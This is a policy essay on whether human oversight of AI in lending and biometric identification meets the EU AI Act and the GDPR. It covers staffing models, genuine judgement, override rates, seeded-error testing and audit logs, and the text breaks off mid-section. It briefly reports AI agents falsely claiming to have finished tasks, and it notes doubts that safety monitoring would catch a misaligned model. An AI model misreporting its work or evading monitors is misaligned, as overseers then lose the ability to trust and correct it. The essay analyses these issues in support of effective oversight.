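In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside opinion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the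 public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was only partly independent. METR doesn't build Anthropic's models, and it plainly felt free to criticise the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They found faults in the reasoning, but they would probably have missed any incident that Anthropic's monitors had also missed, since it could not have been in the report.

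More access would help with this, and METR expects different terms in future. But even with more access, outsiders would still need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on a company's safety tests may only have learned to do well on those tests. An auditor who reran them would get the same scores and be no better informed.

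Until such methods exist, METR's main reason for accepting the low estimate will weaken with each more capable model, even if Anthropic's monitoring stays as good as it is now.

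## Whether oversight done through AI is still human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be people, however well an AI reviewer performs, but it doesn't limit how much of the work their tools may do. The lender could divide the work between staff and AI in at least six ways, from having staff read every file to having a manager take responsibility for decisions that only AI has examined.

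The system stays high-risk in all six cases because human involvement does not change what a system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the Commission's draft guidelines. The lender also remains legally responsible in every case. The cases differ in who, if anyone, could explain a refusal from having examined it.

### Six ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who judges | Who intervenes | Who can answer for a refusal | Meets Article 14? | Avoids "solely automated" under Article 22? |
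|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read every file | Staff | Staff | Staff | The employee who read it | Yes | Yes |
| AI marks doubtful files and staff read those | AI | Staff for marked files, otherwise AI | Staff, for marked files | The employee, for marked files | Arguable | For marked files only |
| Staff read AI summaries | AI | Staff, from facts the AI selected | Staff | The employee, if the summary is accurate | Arguable | Arguable |
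| AI drafts the verdict and reasons, and staff sign | AI | AI, unless the signer examines the file | Staff, at least formally | The signer, perhaps only in name | Doubtful if signing is routine | Not if signing is routine |
| AI decides, and staff set thresholds and audit samples | Staff, in the samples | Staff in advance, AI in each case | Staff, mostly in later cases | Whoever set the thresholds | Arguable | No |
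| AI does everything and a manager is named as responsible | AI | AI | AI | The manager, in name only | No | No |

An arrangement with a "no" in the last column can still be legal, but the lender needs one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits automated decisions.

Only some of these answers rest on settled law. Article 14 plainly requires that people be able to override the system, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) distinguishes from requiring them to be present. Under the GDPR, regulators and a Dutch appeal court have rejected token reviews, and the Court of Justice treats a score as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The "arguable" entries are interpretation, since no court has yet decided whether someone who works from an AI's marks or summaries oversees a system "effectively". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until late 2027 only contracts will settle whether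 a human fallback is real, although the lender's applicants can already raise the question under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Having staff read every file is the safest arrangement. It requires 21 employees and would satisfy both laws under almost any interpretation, provided the employees could overrule the system.

If staff read only the files that an AI reviewer marks as doubtful, the legal answer differs from one applicant to the next. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment in which a manager may consider one candidate's whole application but reject another with a click because of a low automated score. With a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the AI reviewer would mark about 44 of the lender's 600 daily refusals. Nobody would read the other 556, five of which would be wrong. Reading every refusal, plus the 84 approvals that the AI marks,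 would take eight staff.

A reviewer who reads only marked files also relies on the AI to recognise the doubtful ones. The EDPS warns that automated systems often fail to hand over cases they cannot handle, either because they do not detect the problem or because nobody has built a way to pass it on. It suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared. At the lender, that check would catch the salary misread as 5,200 if the applicant had written 52,000 on the form.

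Summaries are quicker to read than files, and at one minute per summary, five people could get through all 2,000. But a summary that gives the salary as 5,200 makes the refusal look sensible. Regulators expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, so the lender's case would be much stronger if staff could open the payslip and regularly did.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a similar weakness in hiring. In the process they study, software extracts facts from CVs, scores candidates and draws up a shortlist before a person makes the final decision. Their compliance toolkit, developed with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, includes a question on whether human oversight follows each critical step or comes only at the end. The misread salary is an extraction error, so someone who reviews only the last step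 would be working from the wrong figure.

When the AI drafts both the verdict and the reasons, the employee may still exercise judgement. A senior lawyer who signs a junior's letter has judged it if they read it against the file and would have rejected a bad one. But a persuasive draft makes a bad one harder to reject. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with machine recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers put volume before accuracy.

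If the AI decides and staff only set thresholds, the lender might argue that people made the decisions when they wrote the rule. The ICO accepts a narrow version of this argument in its draft guidance, which says that a system applying a simple rule set by a human may not be making a separate decision. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A rule refusing everyone under 18 would probably qualify, but one refusing everyone who scores below 60 would not, because the AI works out the score. The ICO likewise classes an insurance premium based on a risk score as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved.

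Article 14 is more open to this arrangement, but Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), is wary of it. Its non-binding guide usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even at high volume, because the harm from a fully automated decision may be hard to reverse, but AESIA concedes that high volume often makes this impossible. For the audits, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example sample. At the lender, that would be 200 files a day, slightly more than two people's work, and would include about four of the 40 errors.

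If the lender names a manager who never looks at the system, there is someone to blame but no oversight. The lender would probably breach Article 26 even if the software's supplier complied with Article 14, because nobody able to oversee the system would be doing so. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had a similar problem in 2020, when an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

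### Two officers and one summary

The Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification is a harder case. It requires that two people have "separately verified and confirmed" a match. Suppose a system matches a face on a street camera with a photograph in a database, and an AI tool compares the images and writes a summary that reports a matching jawline and scar. Two officers read the summary on separate screens, without speaking to each other, and both confirm the match.

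On a literal reading, the two officers have carried out separate verifications. The rule's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, says that one of them may be the person operating the system and that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. It adds that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Those logs would look the same whether the officers had studied the photographs or only the summary.

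The purpose of the rule supports a stricter reading. Suppose an officer who compares the photographs misses 20 out of every 100 false matches. Two officers working independently would together miss only four. Now suppose the summary convincingly misdescribes 30 of the 100 pairs, and an officer who relies on it misses all of these and a fifth of the rest. One officer would then miss 44, and two would miss about 33. The second officer catches four fifths of the first one's misses when both use the photographs, but only about a quarter when both use the summary.

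Sharing evidence does not by itself break the rule, because any two officers have to look at the same camera image. But to verify a match, each officer has to compare the system's claim with something the AI did not write. An officer who reads only the AI's summary has confirmed the match but has hardly verified it. This argument depends on the meaning of "verified", and a court might prefer the literal reading.

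The EDPS checklist asks for several people to oversee high-impact decisions "independently", a stronger word than the Act uses. It also recommends recording how often they agree and having a procedure for resolving disagreements. An easy improvement would be to show one officer only the photographs and the other only the summary. In the example, they would together miss about nine false matches instead of 33.

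### The dilemma

These cases lead to a general argument against the law's requirement:

1. The law requires effective oversight by natural persons.
2. Without help from AI, people cannot oversee effectively at this scale.
3. With help from AI, their judgement depends on what the AI shows them.
4. So the oversight is either ineffective or no longer the work of human judgement alone.

In the lender's case, the claim about scale is partly about cost, since 21 people could read the files. The claim is more convincing for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the abilities listed in Article 14 presuppose a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the article as requiring the level of human oversight to be chosen for each action an agent takes. It concludes that no existing system for enforcing rules on agents as they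 run can do this.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not show that the requirement is impossible to meet. Article 14 lets overseers use tools, so it does not require human judgement alone. An argument that AI-assisted oversight breaks the law needs the further premise that a person who depends on an AI system is not really the one overseeing.

### Is an AI reviewer like a scanner?

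The obvious reply to that further premise is that people routinely rely on instruments. A doctor needs a scanner to see a tumour in a patient's lung, but the diagnosis is still the doctor's. If relying on a machine meant that a judgement was no longer human, very little judgement in modern medicine would be human. The lender's staff could make the same argument about using an AI system to find inconsistencies in 2,000 files.

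This is a good reply to the claim that any dependence is disqualifying. But a scanner usually produces evidence that the doctor must interpret, whereas an AI summary contains only the facts the AI has selected, and a drafted verdict leaves even less to interpret. The difference is one of degree, since some medical tests, such as pregnancy tests, also give an answer rather than an image.

Technicians can also test a scanner on objects whose properties they know, and its errors usually change little between tests. An AI reviewer may do well on ordinary salaries and badly on an unfamiliar payslip format, and a software update can suddenly change its errors. Its supplier may be unable to explain why. Punzi and colleagues found that companies that build on another company's general-purpose model can lack the technical information they need to show compliance, which makes oversight harder for the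 company that uses the product.

An AI reviewer may share the faults of the lender's screening system if both run on the same model. The comparison with a scanner fails most seriously in that case, because a scanner is unrelated to the tumour it examines.

Baum and Laux gauge how deeply a person depends on AI by asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement independently. A radiologist who examines a mammogram after AI has flagged it could have, and so thinks *with* the system. A surgeon who sees AI-generated tissue boundaries overlaid on the patient thinks *through* it, because the surgeon could not make the same judgement without the overlay. An employee who can open the payslip is in the radiologist's position, and one who has only the summary is closer to the surgeon's.

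Long use of an AI system can have the same effect. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an AI warning system for so long that its models have shaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. Even when the clinician overrules an alert, the judgement comes partly from the system. They consider this precarious because effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny. This is a reason to follow the EDPS checklist's advice to periodically test how staff decide without the system.

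AI-assisted oversight is therefore still possible despite the dilemma, but overseers cannot assume that every aid is neutral. The lender can reasonably claim that its staff are overseeing the system if they can check the aid against the original documents, do so often enough to learn its faults, and can act on what they find.

### Setting limits before an agent acts

Another response is for people to make most of their judgements before the AI acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people cannot oversee agents only by reacting to the agents' actions. Approving each action removes the independence that made the agent useful, while reviewing overall results may reveal a harm too late.

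Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It declines some meetings, each time for a sensible reason such as a scheduling clash. But over a week, most of the declined requests come from students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal reveals this pattern, which the research leader would never have approved.

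Under anticipatory oversight, the research leader would first write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For an agent at the lender, these might be:

- **Purposes:** decide on applications for loans of up to €20,000 using the lender's criteria.
- **Boundaries:** never contact an employer without the applicant's consent.
- **Considerations:** do not count irregular income against self-employed people unless it makes repayment less likely.
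- **Escalation triggers:** stop and ask a person if a payslip and a bank statement disagree.

The agent then works within the agenda, and people later inspect the agent's records for patterns and revise the agenda where it fell short. For this to work, people must be able to write reasons and exceptions into the agenda as well as fixed rules, compare the agent's record with it, and get revisions to the agent promptly. Baum and colleagues present this as a complement to reactive oversight, because the escalation triggers bring a person back in.

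The proposal includes an account of who must answer for harm. Suppose the lender's head of credit wrote a careful agenda and inspected the records diligently, but the agent wrongly refused an applicant in a way nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that the head of credit has nothing to answer for, having had no opportunity to respond to the problem. Baum and colleagues reply that the head of credit had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against wrongful refusals in general, and so still owes the applicant an explanation.

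They call this strict moral answerability, because it does not depend on fault. It differs from blame, which is appropriate only if the head of credit can neither justify the refusal nor offer a good excuse for it. The software supplier may also be fully answerable for the same refusal if its agent failed to follow the agenda, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

This gives the applicant somebody to ask for an explanation, but it does not settle whether they are owed compensation, because Baum and colleagues treat legal liability as a separate matter. Their account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs further work where an institution is in charge. At a lender, the supplier, the head of credit and a compliance officer might each set some of the limits, and an applicant could struggle to find out whom to ask.

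Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 because readable records help overseers understand and monitor the system, a clearly expressed agenda helps them interpret its output, and revisions and escalation triggers help them override or stop it. They do not match any part of the approach to the article's clause on automation bias. The article also requires that people can reverse the output "in any particular situation", which a limit set in advance cannot ensure by itself. Compatibility with Article 14 therefore depends on the reactive oversight that accompanies the agenda. An agenda also does not take individual refusals outside Article 22, because no person is involved in each one.

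Under the Act, the supplier would be responsible for building an agent that can follow an agenda, and the lender for writing one. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification" of the system, which would make the lender a provider with a provider's duties.

Baum and colleagues do not claim that today's agents are ready for this. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not, which would make their records a poor basis for inspection. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight. In their view, whether using such agents anyway would breach Article 14 depends on the case.

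### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to anticipatory oversight is that people can set limits only for problems they have thought of. The lender's agenda would not help an applicant whose payslip used an unfamiliar currency format if nobody had written a trigger for it. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky.

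Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda can be complete, so they want people to keep revising it. Revision protects later applicants better than the first ones. If the lender inspects a random 10% of files, an unforeseen fault will have affected ten applicants on average by the time one of them appears in the sample, however rare the fault is. A fault that occurs twice a day would take about a week to find, and one that occurs once a month would take most of a year. The lender could then reopen the earlier refusals, but it could not undo the harm if an agent had revealed applicants' debts to their employers.

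An agenda can also tell the agent to stop whenever a case seems new or uncertain, but this depends on the agent recognising that the case is unusual, so the EDPS's warning about systems that don't hand over difficult cases applies again. A trigger based on an outside fact is more reliable. For example, a mismatch between the payslip and the bank statement would stop the agent regardless of how confident it was or whether the mismatch came from a bad scan, an odd currency format or something nobody had imagined.

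Broad instructions cover more unforeseen cases than precise rules do. "Treat self-employed applicants fairly" applies to situations the head of credit never pictured, while "average the last three years' income" may give an absurd result for someone who spent one of those years on parental leave. But the broad instruction leaves the AI to decide what fairness requires in each case, so the more unforeseen cases the lender wants its agenda to cover, the more judgment it has to leave to the AI.

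## Whether a rule can detect genuine judgement

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, no matter how a lender divides the work between staff and AI. A regulator may want to know whether those people use genuine judgement when they oversee it. A person's decision shows genuine judgement if they examined the case and would have decided differently if the case had been relevantly different.

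### The conditions of genuine judgement

The person needs access to the case itself, which at the lender means the payslip and not only the salary the system read from it. They also need the competence and enough time to assess the case, and the authority to refuse. Finally, their decision must depend on the case, so that a file that differed in a relevant way would have led them to a different answer.

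Operators can have formal authority to override an output, but the EDPS points out that they may still leave it alone because they fear the consequences if they override it and it later proves correct.

Sensitivity is the hardest condition to check. Suppose an applicant earns 14,000 and the system recommends refusal, which the lender's criteria support. One employee opens the payslip, sees 14,000 and confirms. A colleague confirms an identical file without opening anything. Both decisions are correct and leave the same record. The employees differ only in what they would have done if the payslip had shown 52,000.

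That comparison has to be between what the employee did and what they would have done with a different file but the same recommendation. If the applicant had earned 52,000, the system would probably have recommended approval, and the colleague who confirms everything would have approved the loan. So even a rubber-stamped decision changes with the case, but only because the recommendation changes.

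Genuine judgement can still be mistaken. An employee who reads a self-employed applicant's accounts carefully but gives too much weight to one bad year has still exercised judgement. Responding to something irrelevant doesn't count as genuine judgement, as when an employee would have decided differently only if the applicant had a different nationality.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem for autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being in the loop is not enough to give a person control, since they may lack the information or options to influence what happens. The paper proposes tracking and tracing as two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

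Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In one example, a broadcaster shows the previous year's Wimbledon final during a rain delay in this year's. A viewer sees Federer's match point against Nadal and concludes that Federer has won this year's final, which he goes on to do. The viewer's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Similarly, an employee who confirms a sound refusal without reading it is right only by luck, because they would have confirmed an unsound one too.

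A system can also get good results by tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the lender's supplier knows that the system misreads scanned payslips but regards refusals as the lender's business, while the head of credit accepts responsibility for refusals but believes the system reads payslips perfectly. Neither meets the condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies both conditions to an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system took no account of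 the constitution's promise of food, and no particular person was really answerable when it turned people away.

Tracking resembles the sensitivity that genuine judgement requires, but it applies to people and machines together. A well-designed lending system could track the lender's reasons without anybody judging individual files. Those reasons could even be bad, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue wrong goals. A diligent employee could also judge every file in a system that nobody properly understands. A regulator might therefore reasonably want both meaningful human control over the whole arrangement and genuine judgement in each decision.

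### What an override rate can show

The override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes, is the most obvious thing to measure. A perfect reviewer at the lender would override exactly the 40 wrong recommendations out of 2,000, or 2%. But someone who picked 2% of the files at random and reversed them would have the same rate:

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Sound recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions at the end of the day |
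|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 2% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 2% at random | 2% | about 1 | about 39 | about 78 |
| Confirms everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Misses 25% of errors, with 5% false alarms | 6.4% | 30 | 98 | 108 |

The random reviewer leaves the lender with almost twice as many wrong decisions as a reviewer who never reads anything. The reviewer with the highest override rate does the most damage but also finds three quarters of the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with a close review of individual cases.

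An override rate of zero is more informative. An employee who reads 96 files a day would find no error on about one day in seven by chance. Over a five-day week, the chance of 480 files without an error is about one in 16,000. If the employee still hasn't overridden anything by Friday, they are either missing errors or letting them pass, but the rate doesn't show which.

If a regulator required lenders to override at least 1% of recommendations, staff could comply by reversing every hundredth one. Some applicants would then lose loans they qualified for so that the lender could meet the minimum.

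### Time, written reasons and certificates

Review time is good evidence of whether someone exercised judgement only when it is very short. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, the average that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors. But a recorded time of five minutes may mean that an employee read the file or left it open while answering email. A lender could also program the "confirm" button to stay inactive for five minutes, which would lengthen the recorded times even if nobody read the files.

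Written reasons were better evidence of genuine judgement when they took effort to write. Andreas Bauer observes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that generative AI has made persuasive expert documents almost free to produce. An AI system could write 2,000 different explanations a day, each citing the applicant's own income and debts. For the applicant with the misread salary, it would explain convincingly why nobody can repay the loan on 5,200 a year. Even reasons that employees write themselves may not be their own. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

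*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document why they agree with a recommendation as well as why they disagree, and that somebody audit a sample of the agreements. The audit is probably more useful, because an auditor who opens the payslip can see that an explanation based on 5,200 is wrong, even if it reads well.

A training certificate shows at most that someone is competent, and sometimes only that they attended. Highly trained people still defer to machines. Bauer cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians, all of whom would presumably have passed a check of their qualifications, looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

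### Logs and signatures

Automatic logs are harder to fake than certificates, but they often lack the facts a regulator needs. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a system's records can settle a factual question, such as whether a human was able to intervene, only if they classify events in legally relevant terms and record the relation between those events on which the answer depends.

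For example, the lender's log might record that user 17 confirmed a refusal at 10:42. To establish that user 17 could have intervened, a regulator would also need to know whether the user had authority to overrule the system then, and how long they had before the letter went out. In another of Janssen's examples, one AI agent at a company reads confidential documents about a deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and a log can list both without showing whether confidential information passed between the agents.

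A tamper-evident log doesn't solve this, because it proves only that nobody altered the record afterwards. Janssen also accepts that a record with all the right information may be incomplete or false. The argument is so far untested, but Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of record and compare how many questions they answer correctly.

Even a perfect record of this kind would show only that the employee could have intervened. Janssen's criterion covers findings about specific events, and no log could record what the employee would have done with a different payslip, because that never happened.

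Digital signatures have a similar limit. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system in which a responsible person signs a mandate that fixes what an AI agent may do, and an audit trail lets outsiders verify that the record is complete. If the lender used it, a regulator could prove who had allowed the agent to refuse loans unattended, which would help with tracing the refusals to at least one person. But the design limits only the agent's authority, so the agent could still use poor judgement within its permissions. The signature also doesn't show whether the person thought about the mandate before signing it.

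Software can check much of this paperwork. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) presents an AI tool that looks for gaps in AI Act compliance, such as log entries without a timestamp or operator, logs kept for less than the six-month minimum, and systems without a way to override them. These gaps are worth finding, but a lender whose staff confirm every output of the system could have none of them.

Bauer concludes that the ability to override is "invisible in the output", and that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained somebody. Bauer's alternative is for the company to promise customers a payment if the human fallback fails. The payment has to exceed the loss, because customers can't always prove a failure. If a failure costs a customer €1,000 and customers can prove half of all failures, the payment must be €2,000 to compensate them on average. However,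 courts may refuse to enforce a payment well above the loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of human skill as a reason to enforce one.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, is right that ordinary output rarely shows whether a reviewer was careful, since careful and careless reviewers mostly give the same answers. But a regulator can arrange cases in which they would answer differently.

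### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) compares two ways of testing compliance with Article 14. An auditor could work through a checklist, covering points such as whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseers about automation bias. This is easy, but a lender, for example, could tick both boxes without catching a single error. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect faulty outputs and correctly override them.

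Such experiments need people who know how to design and interpret them, and the results may not carry over to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies would find this hardest. But Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

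They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But rubber-stamping can produce a clear result on a checklist, so a regulator would do better to choose some companies for testing at random, including those with flawless paperwork.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that a tester places among real cases to see whether a reviewer catches it. At the lender, a tester could copy the file of the applicant who earns 14,000, change the identifying details, and replace the payslip with one for 52,000. The recommendation would still be to refuse. An employee who confirms the original refusal but objects to the altered one has shown the sensitivity that genuine judgement requires, because the recommendation was the same in both cases. The tester would have to remove the invented files before the lender acted on them.

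Suppose an employee catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. The catch rate is 80%, but with only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 67% to 89%. With 250 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 75% to 84%. Fifty cases are still enough to expose an employee who overrides 2% of files at random, since that person would catch about one of the 50 errors.

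The test also needs sound files with known answers. Otherwise an employee could score 100% by rejecting everything.

When a case has no agreed right answer, as with a self-employed applicant's irregular income, a tester can't plant an error in the ordinary sense. The tester can still give an employee pairs of files that differ in one detail. If a much better income history never changes the employee's decision, the employee is probably not considering it. If a foreign-sounding name does change the decision, the employee is considering something they shouldn't.

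The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, already suggests something similar. *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO does expect organisations to log overrides with reasons and give reviewers manageable caseloads.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, goes further and gives each condition of effective review its own indicator, in a framework for software security. Ghanem measures competence by the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch without help, time by how long they take compared with how long they have, and the authority to stop a system by how quickly they stop it in a drill. Ghanem reports no new experiment, but a company could collect most of these figures in its normal work.

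Ghanem also gives a way to check whether seeded errors resemble real ones, which is to divide a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer does equally well on both. If the lender's employee missed 20% of seeded errors but 40% of the system's own, the ratio would be 2, and 16 real errors a day would get through instead of the eight expected from the test. This could easily happen if testers seed obvious mistakes while the system makes subtle ones.

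### False weapons at airport security

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray machines insert prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a security officer responds to one or misses it, the machine reveals that it was a test and records the result.

The European Commission's *Regulation 2015/1998* (2015), as originally adopted, regulates the practice in some detail. The machine must not warn the officer that a false image is coming, and it must identify each officer and be able to store their results for at least 12 months. National authorities must monitor whether the images are realistic and up to date. Officers who train on the job with false images need a library of at least 6,000 images showing at least 1,500 different articles. Article 14 of the AI Act contains nothing comparable, but the aviation rules show that a law can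 require more than a declaration that somebody is watching.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested how reliable the scores are, using about 1.2 million false images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. That is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images per officer, depending on the period.

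Officers with higher scores were also more likely to find real prohibited items that people tried to carry through security in covert tests. But officers found a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that an officer would catch 90% of actual threats. The airport also had no usable figures on false alarms.

Over the four years, the officers' scores rose until many were near the maximum, so the test distinguished less well between officers. The officers may have improved or come to recognise the images, but Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

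Some false images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 false images. The officers found 34% unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. An officer who learns to look for such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The lender's staff could likewise learn that testers always move a decimal point, and check only for that.

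Testing also changes behaviour. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found evidence that inserted test cases help because they make targets seem more common. If the lender seeded 50 errors among the 960 files that an employee reads in two weeks, about 7% of the files would contain an error instead of 2%, and the employee would probably become more alert. A lender that seeded errors only before an inspection would therefore look better than it usually is. Seeding them all year would measure the lender's normal work and perhaps improve it.

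*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not make breast screening more sensitive than having a second person screen the images. Seeded errors are more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for replacing a second reviewer.

An employee could also pass the test by secretly running every file through an AI tool. The catch rate would be real and would benefit applicants, but it would not be evidence of the employee's own judgement. The lender could repeat part of the test on a computer without such tools. That would show whether the employee can judge a file, but not whether they usually do so themselves.

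### Blind second review and early answers

In a blind second review, another qualified person decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's answer or the machine's. This covers the system's real errors, which seeded files may not resemble. Because those errors are rare, the second reviewer would have to read about 2,500 files to come across 50 of them, which takes 208 hours at five minutes each. Reading 50 files with seeded errors takes about four hours.

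Counting how often the two reviewers agree would be as misleading as the override rate, because an employee who confirms everything would agree with a perfect second reviewer on 98% of files. The lender has to look at the cases where the recommendation was wrong.

In many fields, competent people also disagree about what is wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports how much ten annotators agreed when rating the same 50 decisions by a clinical AI system. It measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and only 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable. All 50 had already been classed as errors in the experiment, and kappa tends to be low when most cases deserve the same answer, so it may understate the annotators' agreement. Still, one reviewer's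 disagreement with another is weak evidence that either failed to exercise judgement.

Alternatively, reviewers can record their own decision before the software reveals its recommendation. In the heart-sound trial, this did not make doctors more accurate, but it showed that they had given up correct answers after seeing wrong ones. A regulator could therefore use early answers as evidence of how often the lender's staff were right at first and then gave way to the software.

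This would take about 15 minutes per file instead of five, so the lender could afford it only for a sample. Staff might also enter a quick guess. Someone who typed "approve" every time would be right in about 70% of cases, but the pattern would be obvious after a day.

### A department and a single decision

A regulator could learn a good deal about a department with these methods. If 21 reviewers each read 50 seeded errors and caught 840 of the 1,050, the department's catch rate would be 80%, with a confidence interval of about 77% to 82%. Reading the files would cost roughly €2,800 in wages, not counting the work of creating them. The regulator could also measure the false alarm rate on files without errors, use a blind second review to check whether real errors are harder to catch, and run a drill to see whether an employee can stop a refusal.

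An 80% catch rate could mean that staff read every file and miss a fifth of the errors, or that they catch every error in four-fifths of the files and never open the rest. Varying how hard the seeded errors are to spot would help distinguish the two. If staff miss mainly the subtle errors, they are probably reading the files but lack skill or time. If they miss a fifth of even the most obvious ones, they are probably leaving files unread.

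A regulator can establish much less about one applicant's refusal. It can sometimes prove that nobody judged the case, because the employee had no access to the payslip, spent one second on the file or had no power to refuse. A justified override is fairly good evidence that somebody did. If an employee reversed the refusal because the payslip showed 52,000, somebody or something must have compared the figures. But most decisions confirm sound recommendations, and a confirmation looks the same whether or not anybody read the file. A regulator can't tell from the department's 80% whether an employee examined a particular applicant's file.

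A rule could therefore require a lender to show that its reviewers catch errors, much as aviation law requires for security officers, but it could not reliably certify that each decision involved genuine judgement. An applicant who doubts a refusal would gain more from a fresh review by someone else than from an inquiry into what the first employee was thinking. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends that regulators verify that appeals lead to re-examination by a different person. It also warns against treating few appeals as a sign that all is well, since applicants may not know how to appeal or may fear it will count against them.

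## What the human is for if AI catches more errors

A rule that requires a lender to show that its reviewers catch errors has an awkward consequence if an AI reviewer catches more. Suppose the lender's employees would catch 30 of the 40 daily errors if they read every file carefully. A new AI reviewer catches the same 30 and eight more, missing two, and raises no more false alarms than the employees would.

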